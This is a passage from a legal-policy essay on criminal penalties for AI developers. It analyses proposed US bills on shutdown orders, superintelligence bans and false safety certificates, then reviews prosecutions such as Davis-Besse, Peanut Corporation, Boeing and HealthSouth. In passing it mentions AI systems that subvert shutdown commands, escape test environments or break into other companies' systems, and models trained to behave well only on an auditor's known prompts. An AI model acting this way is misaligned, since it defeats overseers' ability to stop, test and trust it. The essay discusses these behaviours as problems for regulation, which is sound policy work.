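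The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order before anything had gone wrong, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill's thresholds for casualties and damage match those in California's SB 53. An order could suspend development and internal use as well as public release, so a company could not comply by closing its public service while still training the model in private.

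The bill is also written to stop a company from evading an order by renaming its model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any version the company makes by altering the model, and any model developed after the company receives the order and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. An executive who used such training to copy the banned model's abilities into a new one would still be violating the order.

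The order must describe the dangerous circumstances "with reasonable particularity", set a timetable and list the conditions for lifting the order. These details would help a prosecutor prove wilfulness, because an executive who has read the order knows what it requires. On the reasoning in *Cheek*, a belief that the Secretary misjudged the science would not excuse her.

The order binds the company, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of it and helps them violate it. An engineer who restarts the training run after reading the order could therefore be guilty, but a colleague who did not know about it would not be. The civil penalty of up to $10 million a day applies to anyone the order binds. In theory, an executive could owe it as well as the company, which is unusual among the AI laws and bills considered so far.

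The table compares how the two House bills would treat an executive after an order to shut down a model. It assumes that section 1001 applies to statements made to the officials responsible for the order.

| What the executive does | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Openly refuses to stop | Company pays up to $20 million a day | Up to 10 years in prison, and up to $10 million a day in civil penalties |
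| Keeps the model running and tells officials it is off | Same company penalty, and up to 5 years for the lie | Up to 10 years for defiance and up to 5 for the lie |
| Suspects that one copy is still running but does not look | Company penalty, no criminal offence | Civil penalty, and a crime only if a court treats this as wilful |
| Makes a thorough search and misses one copy | Company penalty possible, unless an exception applies | Civil penalty possible, no crime |

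As the third row shows, the FRONTIER Act has no lesser offence for recklessness. An executive who suspected that the shutdown was incomplete would therefore face up to ten years in prison if prosecutors could prove wilful blindness, and otherwise no criminal penalty.

### Punishing defiance before a judge has ruled

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The company could then apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer but would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

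A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The company could go to court only after a final order, unless it was claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. The court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

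The lack of court review before a final order is a serious problem for a crime that carries ten years in prison. Suppose a company defies a provisional order for three weeks, and the order then lapses without a final order replacing it. No court would ever review whether the evidence had justified the provisional order, but the company's chief executive could still be prosecuted for wilful defiance.

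Supreme Court decisions suggest that prosecutors could rely more safely on a final order than on a lapsed provisional one. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld convictions for breaking wartime price controls, although the defendants could challenge the controls only in a separate court and not at their criminal trial. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about people who returned to the country after deportation, the Court held that prosecutors could not treat an administrative order as conclusive when the defendants had had no effective way to get a judge to review it.

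One solution would be to make defying a provisional order a crime only if a judge had confirmed the order, perhaps within 48 hours. Civil penalties could apply in the meantime. Alternatively, the government could ask a judge to issue the order, as prosecutors do with search warrants. That would delay the order by some hours, and the judge would have to weigh technical evidence quickly. But a judge has less reason than a cabinet secretary to favour or punish a particular company.

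### False reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act punishes lies about safety much less severely than defiance. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model, and may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in it or convey a false impression. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. The bill also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would be almost pointless if "knowingly" meant knowing that the statement was false, because nobody can make a statement in good faith while knowing it is false. A regulator might therefore argue that "knowingly" refers only to making the statement, so that a careless but sincere false claim would also be a violation. Drafters could settle the question by adding a few words to the bill.

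The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor to report at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate. The assessor would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, which would establish when the developer received a warning. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the assessor in writing what it planned to do about the recommendations, and would later have to send the government the assessor's opinion of that plan.

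The section appears to penalise a developer for failing to submit this plan, but not for submitting an inadequate one. A company could honestly write that it intended to fix only half the problems, and carry on. The government's main response would be an emergency order. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The lead assessor must personally certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill forbids assessors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but its civil penalties for this part apply to developers, so under the bill itself a dishonest assessor would probably only lose their licence. The bill leaves criminal punishment to an older law, section 1001, which should apply because the assessor sends the report to a federal official.

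If Congress passed it, the bill would also displace many state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including much of California's SB 53. States could keep general criminal laws that do not single out AI developers. New York could presumably still prosecute someone for knowingly filing a false document, but state offices would receive fewer such documents.

### A liability shield that recklessness removes

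The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3444 in February, would use fault to decide who pays damages after a disaster. It covers cases where a weapon of mass destruction, or criminal-type conduct by a model acting on its own, kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and followed the protocol before release.

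A merely negligent developer that met these conditions would pay nothing. If it released a model without noticing a danger that any competent developer would have found, the victims would bear their own losses. The bill leaves "recklessly" undefined. If an Illinois court required awareness of the risk, as the Model Penal Code does, each warning would make the developer who received it more likely to lose the shield. Some developers might respond by fixing problems, but others might prefer to receive fewer warnings. The published protocol would limit this only partly, because each company would write its own.

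SB 3444 also prohibits false certification. A developer can satisfy the publication conditions by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, and must certify to the state's Attorney General that it has such an agreement. A materially false statement or omission in that certificate violates the Act, whether it is an honest clerical error or a deliberate lie. The bill states no penalty for the violation and does not expressly remove the shield. Illinois later enacted a different bill, SB 315, with the audits and civil penalties described earlier.

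### Twenty years for building a superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules and a review process in place. According to their one-page summary, anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

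The summary specifies no state of mind for the 20-year maximum. In federal criminal law, an attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime, and "circumvent" also suggests a deliberate act. If intent is required, a researcher whose model turned out to be more capable than she expected would not be guilty. But summaries often leave out fault words that the bill contains. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the 20-year term would apply "in some cases", which suggests that some violations would carry a lighter penalty.

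Who can commit the offence matters as much as the state of mind it requires. A training run may involve hundreds of people, from the chief executive who approves the budget to the technician who replaces a broken chip. If the offence covered "any person", a court would have to decide how much each of them knew about the project. An offence limited to people with authority to approve or stop the run would match responsibility more closely, but it would miss a senior researcher who secretly continued the run after her managers ordered her to stop.

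MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the corporate death penalty as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Most American companies hold charters from a state, often Delaware, so a federal law would need its own procedure for dissolving them. It would also need rules for the dissolved company's assets. Creditors normally sell these, and an AI developer's most valuable asset may be the model that led to the prosecution. The proposed department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a model developed in violation of the pause might not be one.

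Dissolution is also very hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm. A court should therefore be able to impose a lighter penalty, such as an outside monitor or a ban on certain training runs, on a company that broke the pause through carelessness.

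### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe 20 years as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The comparison is only partly right, because federal nuclear offences have very different penalties:

| Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
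| Dealing in plutonium or enriched uranium, or running a reactor, without authority | Wilful | Up to 10 years |
| The same unauthorised dealing or operation, intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Wilful, with that intention | Up to life |

The penalty for developing a weapon is heavier than the 20 years the sponsors propose. Training a powerful model during a pause is arguably closer to running a reactor without a licence, since both can be useful and are dangerous mainly when nobody has checked the safeguards. Running an unlicensed reactor carries a maximum of ten years unless the person has a hostile purpose. If the analogy holds, 20 years is too long for someone who breaks the pause to improve a coding assistant, though not long enough for someone who knowingly builds a system able to overthrow the government.

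All these nuclear offences require at least knowledge, so an AI offence that imprisoned reckless developers for 20 years would go further than the nuclear law it is supposedly modelled on. Nuclear law also deals with materials that an inspector can weigh and test, whereas people disagree about what counts as superintelligence.

### Vague definitions

The sponsors' descriptions of superintelligence changed in three weeks. Their earlier summary covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The later definition is narrower than the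 earlier one, which arguably covered chatbots already on sale, but it still does not specify which humans the system must outperform, how to count domains or who would run the tests.

The treatment of dangerous abilities changed in a similar way. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. The later release lists this ability among those whose removal the new department would supervise. If a developer discovers the ability in its model, the first version implies that the model is illegal, while the second implies that the company needs to repair it under supervision.

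American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials prosecute whomever they like. A ban on superintelligence is open to this objection because developers may not know what a model can do until they have finished training it. It would help to require proof that the executive knew the model exceeded human performance in most domains. Prosecutors could prove this easily if her staff had reported it, but would find it very hard if they disagreed.

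The objection is weaker against an offence of defying an order. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" is also vague, but the Secretary decides whether it applies to a particular model, and a person commits the ten-year offence only by disobeying an order they know about. The superintelligence bill could use the same method. The new department could notify a developer that its model was approaching the prohibited level, and the most serious offence could be continuing after that notice. Deliberately hiding a model from the department would need to be a separate offence, or developers could do so to avoid being notified.

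Vague terms cause a different problem in the AI Kill Switch Act. Under that bill, a system escapes control if it pursues an unintended goal, including when it acts against instructions in a high-stakes setting. An agent that deletes the wrong records from a hospital database might qualify, even if the cause was an ordinary software fault. The company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or could face a penalty of $2 million a day. Cautious companies would probably report thousands of minor faults, making the few important reports harder to find.

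### Misuse, lost innovation and the sponsors' replies

A government could also use a shutdown power against a company for political reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act offers limited protection because the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, rules on the company's first appeal and has no deadline for lifting the order. The Act does provide some restraint by requiring proportionate action and a report to Congress. The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. It requires expiry dates for orders and notice to Congress within three days, and it bars all federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block an order that bypassed this procedure.

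The objection about lost innovation applies mainly to the pause. An emergency order affects a particular model, but the pause would stop advanced development by every company in the country, including those with good safety records, until the new department had hired staff and written its rules. The Los Angeles Times describes a debate in Washington about competition with China and considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

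Sanders argues that slowing down is not enough for a society "racing towards a cliff". Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. In their September announcement, the sponsors also cited recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. The sponsors would respond to foreign competition by seeking international agreements and using export controls, but they do not explain how long the United States should keep its own pause if other countries refuse to join. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

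The incidents and promises are good evidence that companies cannot always control their models and that voluntary commitments may not be enough, but they are weaker evidence for a 20-year sentence. A promise to pause when a model becomes too dangerous does not specify when a particular executive should have stopped, and a model may escape a test environment because of a mistake that no prison term would have prevented. The same facts more easily justify the FRONTIER Act's narrower offence, provided that a judge reviews the order before anyone goes to prison for defying it.

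## Prosecutions for false safety certificates and statements

American prosecutors have charged engineers, a pilot, food makers and chief executives with making false statements about safety or company accounts. Juries convicted some and acquitted others, usually depending on what prosecutors could prove the defendant knew.

Defendants charged under section 1001, the federal false-statement offence, usually dispute whether the statement was false, whether it was material (capable of influencing an official decision) or whether they knew it was false. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement was material. Wire fraud, which prosecutors often charge when someone lies to customers, requires both a material falsehood and a scheme to obtain money or property.

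### The Davis-Besse reactor

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station in Ohio. In 2001 engineers at a similar plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's steel lid. A broken nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, wanted the plants most at risk to inspect every nozzle by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling in April 2002, because an earlier shutdown would be expensive.

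To get permission, FirstEnergy had to persuade the NRC that its inspections of the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had been good enough. They were inadequate because boric acid deposits from leaking cooling water had blocked much of the camera's view when workers pushed it through small holes around the lid's edge. The table compares what FirstEnergy told the NRC with what a prosecution expert later found on the inspection videos. The figures come from the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen*, which is attached to *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010).

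| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy reported viewing (of 69) | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough to meet the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because FirstEnergy's safety case assumed that no nozzle was leaking when that year's inspection ended, and that a new crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe. If the inspection had missed nozzles, the calculation was worthless, which made it easy to show that the false figure was material. On 4 December 2001 the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February, citing FirstEnergy's letters as a reason.

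After the shutdown, workers discovered by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved, that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick remained. Claims Journal (2008) described it as the worst corrosion ever found at an American reactor and said it was unclear how close the plant had come to an accident.

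### How prosecutors proved what Geisen knew

David Geisen managed design engineering at the plant. He approved several of FirstEnergy's letters, gave presentations to the NRC and wrote captions for photographs of the lid. In January 2006 prosecutors charged him together with Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had led the 2000 inspection, and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the letters.

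At his trial in 2007, Geisen accepted that the statements were false but testified that he had not known it at the time. The evidence against him was largely circumstantial:

- In 2000 Siemaszko had put a hold on restarting the reactor until the lid was clean. Geisen lifted the hold on the basis that staff would clean the lid first, and they never finished the job.
- In June 2001 Geisen approved a memorandum acknowledging that leaks had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles the year before.
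- Another engineer, Prasoon Goyal, had sent him emails about the deposits and the poor access for cameras.
- An NRC investigator testified, from handwritten notes, that Geisen had admitted watching the inspection videos in August 2001, before the first letter went out. Geisen denied having watched them in full.
- His superiors badly wanted the reactor to keep running, which gave him a motive.

The captions were probably the strongest evidence, because Geisen had written them himself. He called the photographs "representative", although they left out the worst deposits. He also wrote that a pile of acid "was verified to not be active or wet". He told investigators that a colleague had told him this, but the colleague denied it. At trial Geisen said the information came from Siemaszko, who had been recalling a conversation with somebody else.

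The jury convicted Geisen on three of the five counts and acquitted Cook. The trial judge, who called it "a close case", sentenced Geisen to three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and barred him from nuclear work during his probation. A second jury convicted Siemaszko (Department of Justice, *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2008). In *United States v. Siemaszko* (2010), Judge Julia Smith Gibbons upheld his three convictions on the same day she upheld Geisen's.

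FirstEnergy avoided a trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements. Its fine reflected the revenue it had gained by delaying the inspection. Setting a fine this way is better than using a fixed maximum because it removes the profit from lying.

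Prosecutors had offered Geisen a similar agreement, but he refused to admit that he had lied. The trial judge did not let him tell the jury this, although jurors heard that four prosecution witnesses had negotiated with prosecutors about their own cases. Judge Gilbert Merritt, dissenting, would have ordered a new trial for that reason. He thought the jurors might have concluded that Geisen received no offer because he was guiltier than the witnesses.

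### Whether failing to check counts as knowing

The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Geisen without finding that he knew the statements were false, if he had been deliberately ignorant. He had to have been aware of a high probability that the submissions were false or concealed material facts. The judge warned that "carelessness, or negligence, or foolishness" was not enough.

The appeals court approved this instruction and thought the evidence supported it. Geisen had prepared a slide about the inspection videos before Siemaszko had finished reviewing them, and had written the captions from memory without consulting anyone who had carried out the inspections. He knew that deposits had obstructed the inspections, but did not recall ever discussing the claim about 65 nozzles with Siemaszko face to face. The court concluded that he had "deliberately chose[n] not to inform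 himself".

This reasoning is open to criticism because a manager who writes a caption from memory has failed to check it, but has not necessarily done anything to avoid the truth. A year later, in *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court required deliberate actions to avoid learning a fact, and under that test Geisen's conduct looks closer to recklessness. In a brief to the Supreme Court, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, his lawyers warned that thousands of ordinary managers who deal with government officials every day could be at risk if poor preparation counted as deliberate ignorance. The conviction did not depend on this point, however, because the appeals court also found enough evidence that Geisen actually knew.

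A separate case shows how evenly balanced the evidence was. The NRC had barred Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years, and he challenged the order before its Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges. The NRC's rule covered only people who actually knew their information was wrong, and the majority was not convinced that Geisen did. The Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) records that the majority set the order aside and that the NRC's commissioners upheld that decision. The commissioners ruled six weeks after the appeals court affirmed his conviction. FirstEnergy had written to Geisen that his performance was disappointing but that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct.

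The criminal verdict did not bind the board because the jurors had not specified whether Geisen knew the truth or avoided learning it. A judge could prevent this in an AI case by asking the jury to answer the two questions separately. The answers would also help at sentencing.

The NRC later considered adding deliberate ignorance to its own rule. Five of the six commenters opposed the change, and the agency dropped it in 2015. In its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the NRC explained that staff would struggle to prove what a person had believed. It also expected that most evidence of deliberate ignorance would help to prove actual knowledge anyway. Both reasons would apply to an AI regulator, so a law on false certificates would probably gain more from an offence of recklessness, like Britain's, than from a broader definition of wilful blindness.

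### False laboratory results for peanuts

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to other food companies, which often required each shipment to include a certificate of analysis, a summary of laboratory tests, including tests for salmonella. Staff sent certificates stating that products were free of dangerous bacteria when nobody had tested them, or when the laboratory had found salmonella. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in the company's products made more than 700 people ill, and health officials linked nine deaths to the outbreak.

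Prosecutors had much better evidence of knowledge than in Geisen's case. When the company's owner, Stewart Parnell, was told in 2007 that salmonella results for one shipment were not yet available, he replied by email, "just ship it". Two former plant managers pleaded guilty and testified against him. The truth was also hard to dispute, because the laboratory's records showed whether a product had passed a test.

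In 2014 a jury convicted Parnell of offences including conspiracy, fraud, obstruction of justice and selling contaminated food. A judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, who sold the products to a large customer, received 20 years, and the quality manager received five years for obstruction. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the peanuts had killed anyone. Federal sentencing guidelines for fraud recommend longer terms for larger losses and more victims, which helps explain why Parnell's sentence was so much longer than Geisen's.

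An AI developer that sends false safety results to business customers could be charged with wire fraud, even if no official ever sees the results. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains a contract through a material lie can commit wire fraud without meaning to cause the customer a financial loss. A developer could therefore be guilty even if its model was worth what the customer paid. The maximum sentence for wire fraud is normally 20 years, compared with five under section 1001. If the developer gave the model away, wire fraud would be much harder to prove, because the developer might not have been trying to obtain money or property.

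### Boeing's agreements and a pilot's acquittal

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, dealt with the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decided how much training pilots would need. The officials didn't learn about the change and left MCAS out of their report on pilot training. The software later played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

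In November 2016 Forkner flew a simulator in which MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The message helped the defence as well as the prosecution, because it suggested that his earlier statements had been honest mistakes. Prosecutors therefore had to rely on what he did afterwards. They alleged that he kept the change from the FAA and asked officials to leave MCAS out of the training report, so that airlines would pay for the aircraft without expecting expensive simulator training. His lawyers argued that engineers had never properly told him about the change and that he was complaining about a faulty simulator. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

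In a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021, Boeing had already admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA. It accepted criminal responsibility for the deception and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of those pilots. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a company may sign such an agreement to protect its business, and its admissions are not tested at trial.

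In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he disagreed that this was in the public interest. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

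Forkner and Geisen each learned that something they had told a regulator was wrong. Geisen realised after a meeting on 11 October 2001 that his slide had overstated what the 1998 and 2000 videos showed, and he decided to correct it in later submissions. An AI law could require anyone who signs a certificate to correct it within a fixed number of days of learning that it is wrong. A prosecutor could then prove the offence from the date of a single message, without showing that the original statement was a lie.

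### The chief executive who signed

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for falsely certifying accounts under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an offense with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, so prosecutors could easily prove that the accounts were materially false, but they also had to prove that Scrushy knew they were false.

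All five people who had served as the company's chief financial officer pleaded guilty and testified that he did. One had secretly recorded conversations with him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these executives had run the fraud without his knowledge and were accusing him to shorten their sentences. The recordings were ambiguous, and prosecutors had few documents linking him to the false entries. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all 36 charges.

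Four years later, in a civil case brought for HealthSouth's shareholders, an Alabama judge found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. Civil cases have a lower standard of proof, so a civil penalty or a ban on holding office could reach some executives whom a jury would acquit.

The certificate did little to help prosecutors prove that Scrushy knew of the fraud. He had certified that the accounts were accurate, but he could still argue that others had deceived him. If the law had also required him to list the documents he had reviewed and the people he had questioned, he would have had to commit himself to those details before anyone discovered the fraud. A dishonest executive could still have questioned the right people and ignored their answers, but those people could then have testified about specific conversations.

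### Why these cases are not a fair sample

We cannot infer from these verdicts how often prosecutors would win an AI case, because people usually investigate a safety statement after something goes wrong. If the cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse had not moved, the hole might have stayed hidden for longer, and perhaps nobody would have compared the videos with the table. False statements about equipment that never fails are much less likely to be discovered.

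Prosecutors then choose among the suspects. At Davis-Besse, Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements, so no jury decided whether they were guilty. Prosecutors tend to drop cases without good emails or cooperative witnesses. The cases here are also famous, and a famous acquittal may attract more attention than dozens of guilty pleas. These cases are more useful for seeing which kinds of evidence persuade a jury than for estimating a conviction rate.

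### True words and honest opinions

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath when his company went bankrupt. A lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that the company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Switzerland for nearly five years. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States*, the decision on literally true answers mentioned earlier, because the lawyer should have noticed the evasive answer and asked again.

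A regulator who receives a certificate can't immediately ask a follow-up question, so the form must require all the information that matters. At Davis-Besse, for example, FirstEnergy reported how many nozzles staff had "viewed", but the NRC cared about how many they had seen well enough to detect a leak. Even if the 1998 figure of 50 nozzles had been accurate, officials would have learned little from it about the quality of the inspection.

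The NRC also had a rule that all information from a nuclear operator must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A rule like this can create the duty to disclose that was missing in *Safavian*. An AI law could include the same requirement, but a criminal court would need guidance on what counts as complete, because a large evaluation can produce millions of pages of model output and a regulator would not want all of them.

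The Supreme Court considered when an opinion counts as a false statement in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a civil case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later alleged that some of the contracts involved illegal kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false supporting fact.

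The Court added that an honest opinion can still mislead by omission. Investors expect a company that gives an opinion on the law to have some reasonable basis for it. The company may therefore be liable if it never consulted a lawyer, or if it knew that the government took the opposite view and did not tell investors. But it does not have to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a contract and one junior lawyer has reservations, the company can normally leave out the junior lawyer's view.

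The *Omnicare* rule on omissions comes from a securities statute that expressly covers them, so a criminal court would not have to apply it to an AI certificate. Courts would be more willing to apply it if the AI law required the signer to disclose known evidence against her opinion.

### Three certificates for an AI model

Suppose an AI law requires an officer to sign one of three statements before her company releases a model. The table shows how a prosecutor might prove that each was false, and how better wording could help.

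| Certificate | Evidence that it was false | What a dishonest officer might argue | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All required tests were run" | The logs contain no results for one of the required tests | The test did run, though it crashed halfway, or an earlier version of the model passed it | List each test with the model version, the date and the number of completed attempts |
| "No unresolved critical findings" | The company's records include an open finding that testers rated critical | A manager had lowered the rating, or engineers had written a fix | List every finding that anyone ever rated critical, who closed it and what evidence they had |
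| "The model is safe" | She told a colleague that she thought it was dangerous | It was safe enough for its intended use | State what she read, what she concluded and which results or experts pointed the other way |

The statement about tests is the easiest to prove false. If the law lists 12 tests and the logs contain results for 11, expert witnesses have little to disagree about. The prosecutor still has to show that the officer knew a test was missing, but a single message telling her so may be enough. The missing test would usually be material too, because a regulator could delay the release until the company had run it.

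Proving that a critical finding was unresolved is harder, because the company decides which findings are critical and when to close them. FirstEnergy attributed the acid on the lid to leaking flanges, a less alarming fault than a leaking nozzle. It could then report that it had seen no sign of nozzle leaks, although the deposits might have been hiding them. An AI company could similarly relabel an escape from a test environment as a configuration error. If the certificate has to list every finding that anyone ever rated critical, the regulator will see when managers have lowered a rating.

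A statement that the model is safe is an opinion. If a model gives useful help with a cyberattack in one of every 10,000 attempts, honest experts may disagree about whether it is safe to release. A later disaster would not prove that the officer had lied, because she could have sincerely underestimated the danger. Unless she wrote down her real opinion, the prosecutor would have to argue that nobody who had seen the evidence could have believed the model was safe. That argument might persuade a jury in an extreme case, but in most cases convicting her on it would come close to punishing her for poor judgement.

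A legislature should therefore reserve criminal penalties for false statements of specific fact. California's legislature could have narrowed the perjury clause in SB 1047 in the same way. A legislature can still require the officer to give her overall opinion, because the regulator and the public need to know it. If the opinion is unreasonable, the regulator could refuse to approve the release or seek a civil penalty.

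If a certificate only has to state facts, a company could run a few easy tests, pass them all and truthfully certify that it had done so. A criminal penalty for false certificates would therefore protect the public very little if each company chose its own tests. Somebody outside the company has to choose the tests and update them as models improve, which is likely to be harder than drafting the offence.

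### Relying on colleagues or a paid auditor

The officer who signs a safety certificate rarely runs the tests herself. If the head of testing tells her that all 12 tests are complete, and she believes him and certifies it, she has not knowingly made a false statement, even if one test was never done. Otherwise the law would be unworkable, because no executive can personally check every log.

The officer has a weaker defence if she also had information that contradicted the certificate. Geisen argued that he had relied in good faith on Siemaszko, who had first-hand knowledge of the inspections. But Geisen had already received information about the deposits in his own paperwork and Goyal's emails. If the officer received a message on Monday that one test had crashed, then certified on Friday that all the tests were complete, the prosecutor would ask what had changed. A record that engineers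 had rerun the test on Wednesday would probably clear her.

A subordinate who deceives an honest officer into making a false statement can be guilty even if she is not. Section 2 of Title 18 covers anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if he had done it himself. If the head of testing invents a result so that the officer will unknowingly pass it on to a federal agency, prosecutors can charge him as if he had signed the statement.

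Extra signatures don't necessarily prevent false statements. FirstEnergy attached an internal cover sheet to each letter for reviewers to sign. Geisen signed one for both himself and his supervisor, and testified that his review consisted of reading the parts about the plant's design and checking that the right people on his staff had signed. Goyal signed although he was uncomfortable with how the letter described the inspections. Each reviewer could take some comfort from the others' signatures. It would be better for each person to certify only what they did or saw. For example, the head of testing would certify the results, and the officer would certify that she read them.

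Relying on a paid auditor can also show good faith. American courts generally expect a defendant who relies on professional advice to have told the adviser all the important facts and followed the advice honestly. The auditor's approval therefore does not protect an officer who hides the crashed test from the auditor.

An auditor's approval is weak evidence that a certificate is true if the company can influence what the auditor examines. In 2008 an inspector paid by the Peanut Corporation rated its Georgia plant "superior". Nestlé had twice sent its own inspectors to the company's plants and decided not to buy from it. At HealthSouth, staff knew the auditors looked only at entries above a certain size, so they kept many of the false ones below $5,000. An AI company that knows which prompts an auditor will use could train its model to behave well on those prompts without correcting dangerous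 behaviour on others.

A certificate could make this kind of deception easier to prosecute. The officer could certify that the auditor examined the version of the model that the company is releasing, which investigators could check against the company's release records. She could also certify that she knows of no test result withheld from the auditor, and a single email to her about a withheld result could be enough to disprove that claim.

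## Prosecutions for failing to act after a warning

A manager can commit a crime by leaving a known danger in place, even without signing a false certificate. American prosecutors have won such cases against a supermarket president, a coal executive and two importers of dehumidifiers. They could have convicted the supermarket president without proving that anyone had warned him. In the coal case, repeated warnings helped prove that the executive acted wilfully. In the dehumidifier case, reports of fires created the duty that the importers broke.

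### Rats in two warehouses

In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to John Park, the president of the grocery chain Acme Markets, about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse and found rodents there too. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would correct the problem. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating food.

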